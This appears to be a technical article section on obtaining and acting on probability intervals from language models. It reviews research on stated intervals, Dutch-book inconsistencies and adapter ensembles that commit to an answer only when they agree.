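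Long continuations are a demanding test because small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step, it will do so at least once in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. They suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on the coin tosses, which fits the evidence that post-training disturbs calibration. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

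## Obtaining probability intervals from language models and acting on them

Suppose one model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The average for each answer is 0.5, the same as if both models had given 0.5 and 0.5. Keeping the lowest and highest probabilities instead of the average distinguishes the two cases. Each answer's interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7 when the models disagree and has zero width when they agree.

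An operator can get a probability interval by asking one model to state it, or by collecting probabilities from several models and taking the lowest and highest. Neither is difficult, but it is harder to tell whether a wide interval means the models lack knowledge.

### Asking a model for a range

*Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) presents prompts for several kinds of uncertainty report. It calls uncertainty first-order if it comes from a question having several right answers, and second-order otherwise. This roughly matches the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

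The method measures first-order uncertainty with betting prices. For each candidate answer, the model prices a ticket that pays $1 if that answer is right. The prices must add up to $1, and the program prompts the model again if they don't. The entropy of the prices is the uncertainty score. For example, a model asked which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup might price England and Wales at $0.50 each, because they hosted it together, which gives a score of 0.69 nats.

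The simplest way to elicit second-order uncertainty is to ask the model for the lowest and highest plausible probabilities that each answer is correct. Another method is to ask for precise probabilities several times, or to ask several models, and use the lowest and highest replies as the bounds. A third is to ask for possibility scores, which rate how plausible each answer is from 0 to 1. These don't have to add up to 1, so a model can rate two answers as fully plausible. The model also rates the possibility that the right answer is missing from the list.

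The imprecision of a single answer is the width of its interval. For a whole question, it is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of answers. The number of groups doubles with every answer added, so Yang and colleagues use a limit that is easier to compute:

imprecision ≤ 1 − sum of the lower probabilities.

This limit holds for any group of answers. The group's upper probability is 1 minus the lower probability of the remaining answers, so the gap between its upper and lower probabilities is 1 minus the lower probability of the group and that of the remaining answers. Each of these two lower probabilities is at least the sum of its members' lower probabilities, so the gap is at most 1 minus the sum of all the answers' lower probabilities. This limit is 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.4 for the models that disagree and 1 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0 for the models that agree. With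 possibility scores, the imprecision is the second-highest score divided by the highest.

Two of these prompts work poorly for questions with several right answers. A model that knows the fire triangle should rate heat, fuel and oxygen as fully plausible, but its imprecision is then 1, the maximum, even though it knows the answers. The interval prompt asks how likely each answer is to be correct, which is close to 1 for all three, but also requires the lower probabilities to sum to at most 1. A model can comply by giving each a lower probability of a third, which correctly makes its imprecision 0 but misstates how likely each answer is to be correct.

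### Changing the noise and the examples separately

Yang and colleagues tested these scores on a task that let them control both kinds of uncertainty. GPT-5 mini saw examples of words transformed by a hidden rule and had to transform a new one. The rule replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet and moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes RNCCY. It then puts each letter in lower case with probability p, which might give RnCCy. More examples help a model learn the rule but can't help it predict which letters will be in lower case. The researchers ignored case when grading the answers.

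In one test, the model saw 80 examples while the noise level p rose from 0 to 0.5. Uncertainty measured by betting prices or by an ordinary confidence percentage rose roughly linearly. The stated intervals and the intervals from repeated runs stayed nearly the same width, while the possibility scores were somewhat more sensitive to the noise. In the other test, p stayed at 0.25 and the number of examples rose to 80. The model made fewer errors with more examples, and its stated intervals narrowed at a similar pace. The other two second-order scores also fell, but the ordinary confidence percentage did not reflect the improvement.

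Most research on stated confidence has no control like this. A signal of ignorance should change with the number of examples but not with the noise, and the stated intervals behaved this way. But the model can see how many examples the prompt contains, and it might narrow its interval because people are usually surer after 80 examples than after five, regardless of what it has learned from them. The noise is also easy to see because the examples mix upper and lower case, whereas a trivia question doesn't show how many right answers it has.

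### Do intervals predict mistakes?

Yang and colleagues also measured how often each score ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The table covers questions with one right answer. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice exam questions, while the MAQA and AmbigQA questions are open-ended. Each test used 200 questions and five repeats.

| Method | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: MAQA | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MMLU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MAQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AmbigQA |
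|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Confidence in the best of four candidates | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Stated interval | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Interval from five runs | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
| Possibility scores | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |

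For GPT-5, stated intervals were hardly better than plain confidence. The difference on MMLU-Pro was 0.003, while the plain-confidence score typically varied by about 0.02 between repeats. Gemini's gains were larger, at 0.04 to 0.05. On MMLU-Pro, more than half of Gemini's gain also appeared when the prompt asked for four candidates with ordinary probabilities, so some of that gain may come from considering several answers at once.

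The width of a probability interval doesn't determine how likely an answer is to be wrong. An answer whose probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51 is wrong about half the time, while an answer with an interval from 0.6 to 1 is wrong less often, even though its interval is 20 times as wide. If width predicts mistakes, this is probably because models give wide intervals to answers to which they also assign lower probabilities. The table therefore doesn't show that knowing the width as well as a single probability helps predict mistakes.

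On questions with several right answers, betting prices detected the ambiguity better than semantic entropy and two other methods. This may be due more to the prompt than to the bets, because the prompt tells the model to consider other readings of the question and other equally correct answers. To predict mistakes on AmbigQA, the researchers multiplied the entropy of the prices by the imprecision, which worked better than the alternatives. However, they accepted only one reference answer per question. A model that answered "Wales" was marked wrong if the key had "England", even though both were correct, so uncertainty about which correct answer was in the key helped to predict these "mistakes".

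Comparison with the Wikipedia-based reference distributions of Tomov and colleagues comes closer to testing the strong claim. The interval methods ranked questions by the model's divergence from p* more consistently than the other methods. The entropy of the betting prices ordered pairs of MAQA* questions the same way as the entropy of p* 73% of the time, compared with 66% for the entropy of the model's predictions. This is encouraging because semantic entropy was close to chance at ranking these questions by divergence.

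The interval prompt costs about as much as asking for a percentage, and less than half as much as generating clarifications of the question.

### Is there a set behind the stated interval?

A model that writes "0.3 to 0.7" for "England" may have produced two plausible numbers without any credal set that would determine its intervals for related events, such as "not England". Yang and colleagues check that the lower probabilities in a reply sum to at most 1, but a program that repeats the question until the numbers pass can hide how often they fail.

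Ordinary probabilities from language models are often inconsistent with one another. Someone who gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes that can't both happen should be willing to pay a total of $1.10 for two tickets, one on each outcome, that pay $1 if it happens. They will lose at least 10 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of future events. When they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, for almost every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a Dutch book. When they asked in a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They suggest that the answers from separate conversations don't come from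 a lasting shared representation.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the size of the inconsistencies. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 events about a stock's next daily return, then computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 for the combined range, which guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once removed nearly all of the profit. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase the profit about tenfold, and even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had a measurable effect.

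An operator should therefore ask about all the candidate answers in one conversation. But the model's probabilities may be consistent there only because its earlier numbers are in the context and it can add. Consistent probabilities can also be wrong, as when a forecaster gives a false answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0.

Updating on new evidence is a more demanding test. If a model gives the lopsided coin an interval from 0.3 to 0.7, seeing one head should move the interval to between 0.70 and 0.87, while the fair coin's probability should stay at exactly 0.5. Current reasoning models can probably do this calculation. When Filbry and colleagues supplied the starting probabilities and a full description of the possible experiments, models with reasoning on updated almost exactly, while the same models with it off did badly. For harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run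 code.

Passing the coin test would show that a model can work with a credal set when the prompt describes one, but not that it was using one when it first wrote "0.3 to 0.7". An operator may not need the model to have its own credal set, because the set could be stored outside the model. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's beliefs and carrying it from one conversation to the next, and this record could hold a credal set as easily as a single distribution.

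Stated intervals can also be too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on estimating quantities with intervals that were supposed to contain the true value 99% of the time. On average, the intervals contained it only 65% of the time. A correction based on conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to decide how much to adjust the intervals, raised this to 99%. Each of these intervals could be checked against one known value. Checking an interval for a probability requires groups of questions, because a single right or wrong answer can't show whether the interval was correct.

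### Committing only when fine-tuned models agree

The alternative to a stated interval is to build the credal set from actual models. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, took an open model, kept its parameters fixed and trained five adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. The adapters learned from different resamples of the same data. They also differed in size, learning rate and which parts of the model they modified. For a multiple-choice question, the program works as follows:

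1. Each adapter gives a probability to every token that could start the answer.
2. The program records the lowest and highest probability for each token.
3. It discards every token whose highest probability is below the largest of the lowest probabilities.
4. If one token is left, the program commits to it. Otherwise it returns all the tokens that are left.

Suppose the adapters give option A probabilities between 0.55 and 0.80, option B between 0.10 and 0.35, and every other option less than 0.10. Under the interval dominance rule, the program commits to A because A's lowest probability, 0.55, is above B's highest, 0.35. If one adapter instead gave A 0.30 and B 0.60, the program would return both A and B.

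Open-ended answers need a further step because adapters can give the same answer in different words. In one example, a passage says that families prepare special holiday meals for Diwali, and the question is what they make for the event. The probability that the answer started with "special" ranged from 0.03 to 0.94 because some adapters gave more probability to the capitalized "Special", so the program could not commit to a first token. It then wrote out the likely answers and used the adapters to judge which ones meant the same thing. All five candidates did, and their combined probability was at least 0.78 under every adapter. The program committed to this answer, which was correct. It adds the probability of any answers it didn't write out to the upper limit of every meaning, which makes it more cautious.

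The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, the program committed to an answer on 73–91% of questions, and 89–98% of those answers were right. Much of this performance comes from having five adapters and does not depend on keeping the intervals. When the researchers instead averaged the adapters' probabilities and had the program answer the same number of questions, choosing those with the lowest entropy, accuracy was at most two percentage points lower and was once slightly higher.

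The rule had a clearer advantage when the prompt contained misleading material. Replacing or altering the supporting fact in one of the science sets reduced the share of questions the rule answered from 87–92% to 65–71%. On CoQA, which asks about a passage, corrupting the passage reduced that share from 31–48% to 4–8%. The researchers also gave the averaged adapters an entropy threshold, set so that they answered the same share of uncorrupted questions as the rule. With two of the three models, the averaged adapters then answered more of the corrupted questions than the rule did. The rule still gave about 37 answers to corrupted CoQA questions across the three models, and only about 11 were right.

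### What to do with an interval

The commitment rule alone does not separate ignorance from knowledge of several right answers. In the example that opened this section, it returns both answers whether the models disagree or both assign each a probability of 0.5. If all five adapters have learned the fire triangle and give each part a probability of a third, the rule returns all three parts, even though any one would satisfy a user who asked for one. An operator also has to look at the interval widths. Wide intervals suggest that the models disagree, and narrow ones suggest that they agree on how to divide their probability. That agreement doesn't show whether several answers are right or the adapters share the same uncertainty about which one is.

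The rule can also commit to an unlikely answer. If every adapter gives three options probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the program commits to the first, because 0.34 is above 0.33. Manchingal and colleagues offer a version that includes a penalty of κ for a wrong answer. The program then answers only if the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ), the break-even confidence.

When κ rose from 0.5 to 4, the share of CoQA questions that the Llama model answered fell from 54% to 16%, and its accuracy rose from 93% to 100%. With κ at 1, the break-even point is 50%, and the decisions matched those of the original rule on at least 98% of open-ended questions. This match is unsurprising, because if every adapter assigns more than half of its probability to one answer, no other answer can be more probable under any adapter.

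An interval affects the decision only if the break-even point falls inside it. Suppose an answer has an interval from 0.6 to 0.9. A penalty of 1 gives a break-even point of 0.5, so answering is the better choice under every distribution in the set. A penalty of 19 raises the break-even point to 0.95, so declining is better under every distribution. With a penalty of 3, the break-even point is 0.75, and the better choice depends on the distribution. A search or a second opinion is most likely to be worthwhile in this last case, provided the interval reflects something the search could settle.

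### What determines the width

Adding a model to an ensemble can widen an interval, by lowering the minimum or raising the maximum, but can never narrow it. In one test with the Llama model, the program committed to a first token on 39% of questions with two adapters and 27% with five, although the model's underlying knowledge was the same. Interval widths are therefore comparable only between ensembles of the same size.

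The choice of members matters as much as their number. On trivia questions with a supporting passage, the adapters' best answer was right 76–86% of the time, but the program committed to an answer on only 1–6% of questions. One adapter had learned to write answers in lower case while the others used capitals, and the program treated much of that difference in style as uncertainty. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) built credal sets from measures of how varied a model's stories were under five sampling settings. They report that the choice of setting contributed 39–72% of what they call epistemic uncertainty. Changing the sampling setting doesn't change what a model has learned, so that part of the spread isn't ignorance in the ordinary sense.

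Repeated runs of one model can have the opposite problem. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, and 95% of its probabilities were identical across all five runs. Nearly all intervals built from those runs would have had zero width, even though a stock's next-day movement is uncertain.

| Source of the interval | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One stated interval | Nothing | The model, the prompt and the random draw |
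| Repeated runs | The random draw | The model and the prompt |
| Adapters on one model | The resample of the training data and the fine-tuning settings | The base model and everything it learned |
| Different models | Training methods, size and some of the data | Much of the public text they learned from |

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members differ in something that affects that error. Five adapters on one base model control for accidents of fine-tuning, but they all inherit the base model's misconceptions, so their interval can be narrow even when they are wrong. Using different models controls for more, though these also share many errors. An interval stated by a single model controls for none of this, but it could reflect a gap in knowledge that every member of an ensemble shares, if the model has learned to recognise such gaps.

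Wide intervals can make measured coverage look better than it is. Manchingal and colleagues grouped the multiple-choice questions by the midpoint of the chosen answer's interval, and accuracy fell inside the group's average interval in 24 of 30 groups. Many of those intervals were wide, with an average width of 0.40 to 0.48 in each test, so accuracy could easily fall inside them. The most confident group in each of the six tests held 58–88% of the questions and had intervals only 0.02 to 0.04 wide. Accuracy fell inside the interval in two of those six groups and slightly below it in the other four.

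Someone who plans to rely on intervals can run several checks on questions like those their users ask:

- Take answers with similar midpoints but different widths, give the model a relevant document and ask again. If width measures ignorance that the document could reduce, the probabilities with wide intervals should move more.
- Repeat one example many times in a prompt. The interval should stay much wider than it does after the same number of different examples.
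- Compare matched questions that have one right answer and several. The width should not depend on how many there are if the model knows the subject equally well.
- Average the same models' probabilities and answer the same number of questions. If accuracy is no lower, the average may be enough for choosing which questions to answer.
- Report width and coverage together, separately for narrow and wide intervals. No continuous single-number score makes an honest interval the only best report, so one overall score can't replace this.
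- Remove each member of an ensemble in turn. If one member causes most of the width, look at whether it disagrees about the facts or only about capital letters.
- Include popular misconceptions with known answers, and count how often a wrong answer gets a narrow interval.
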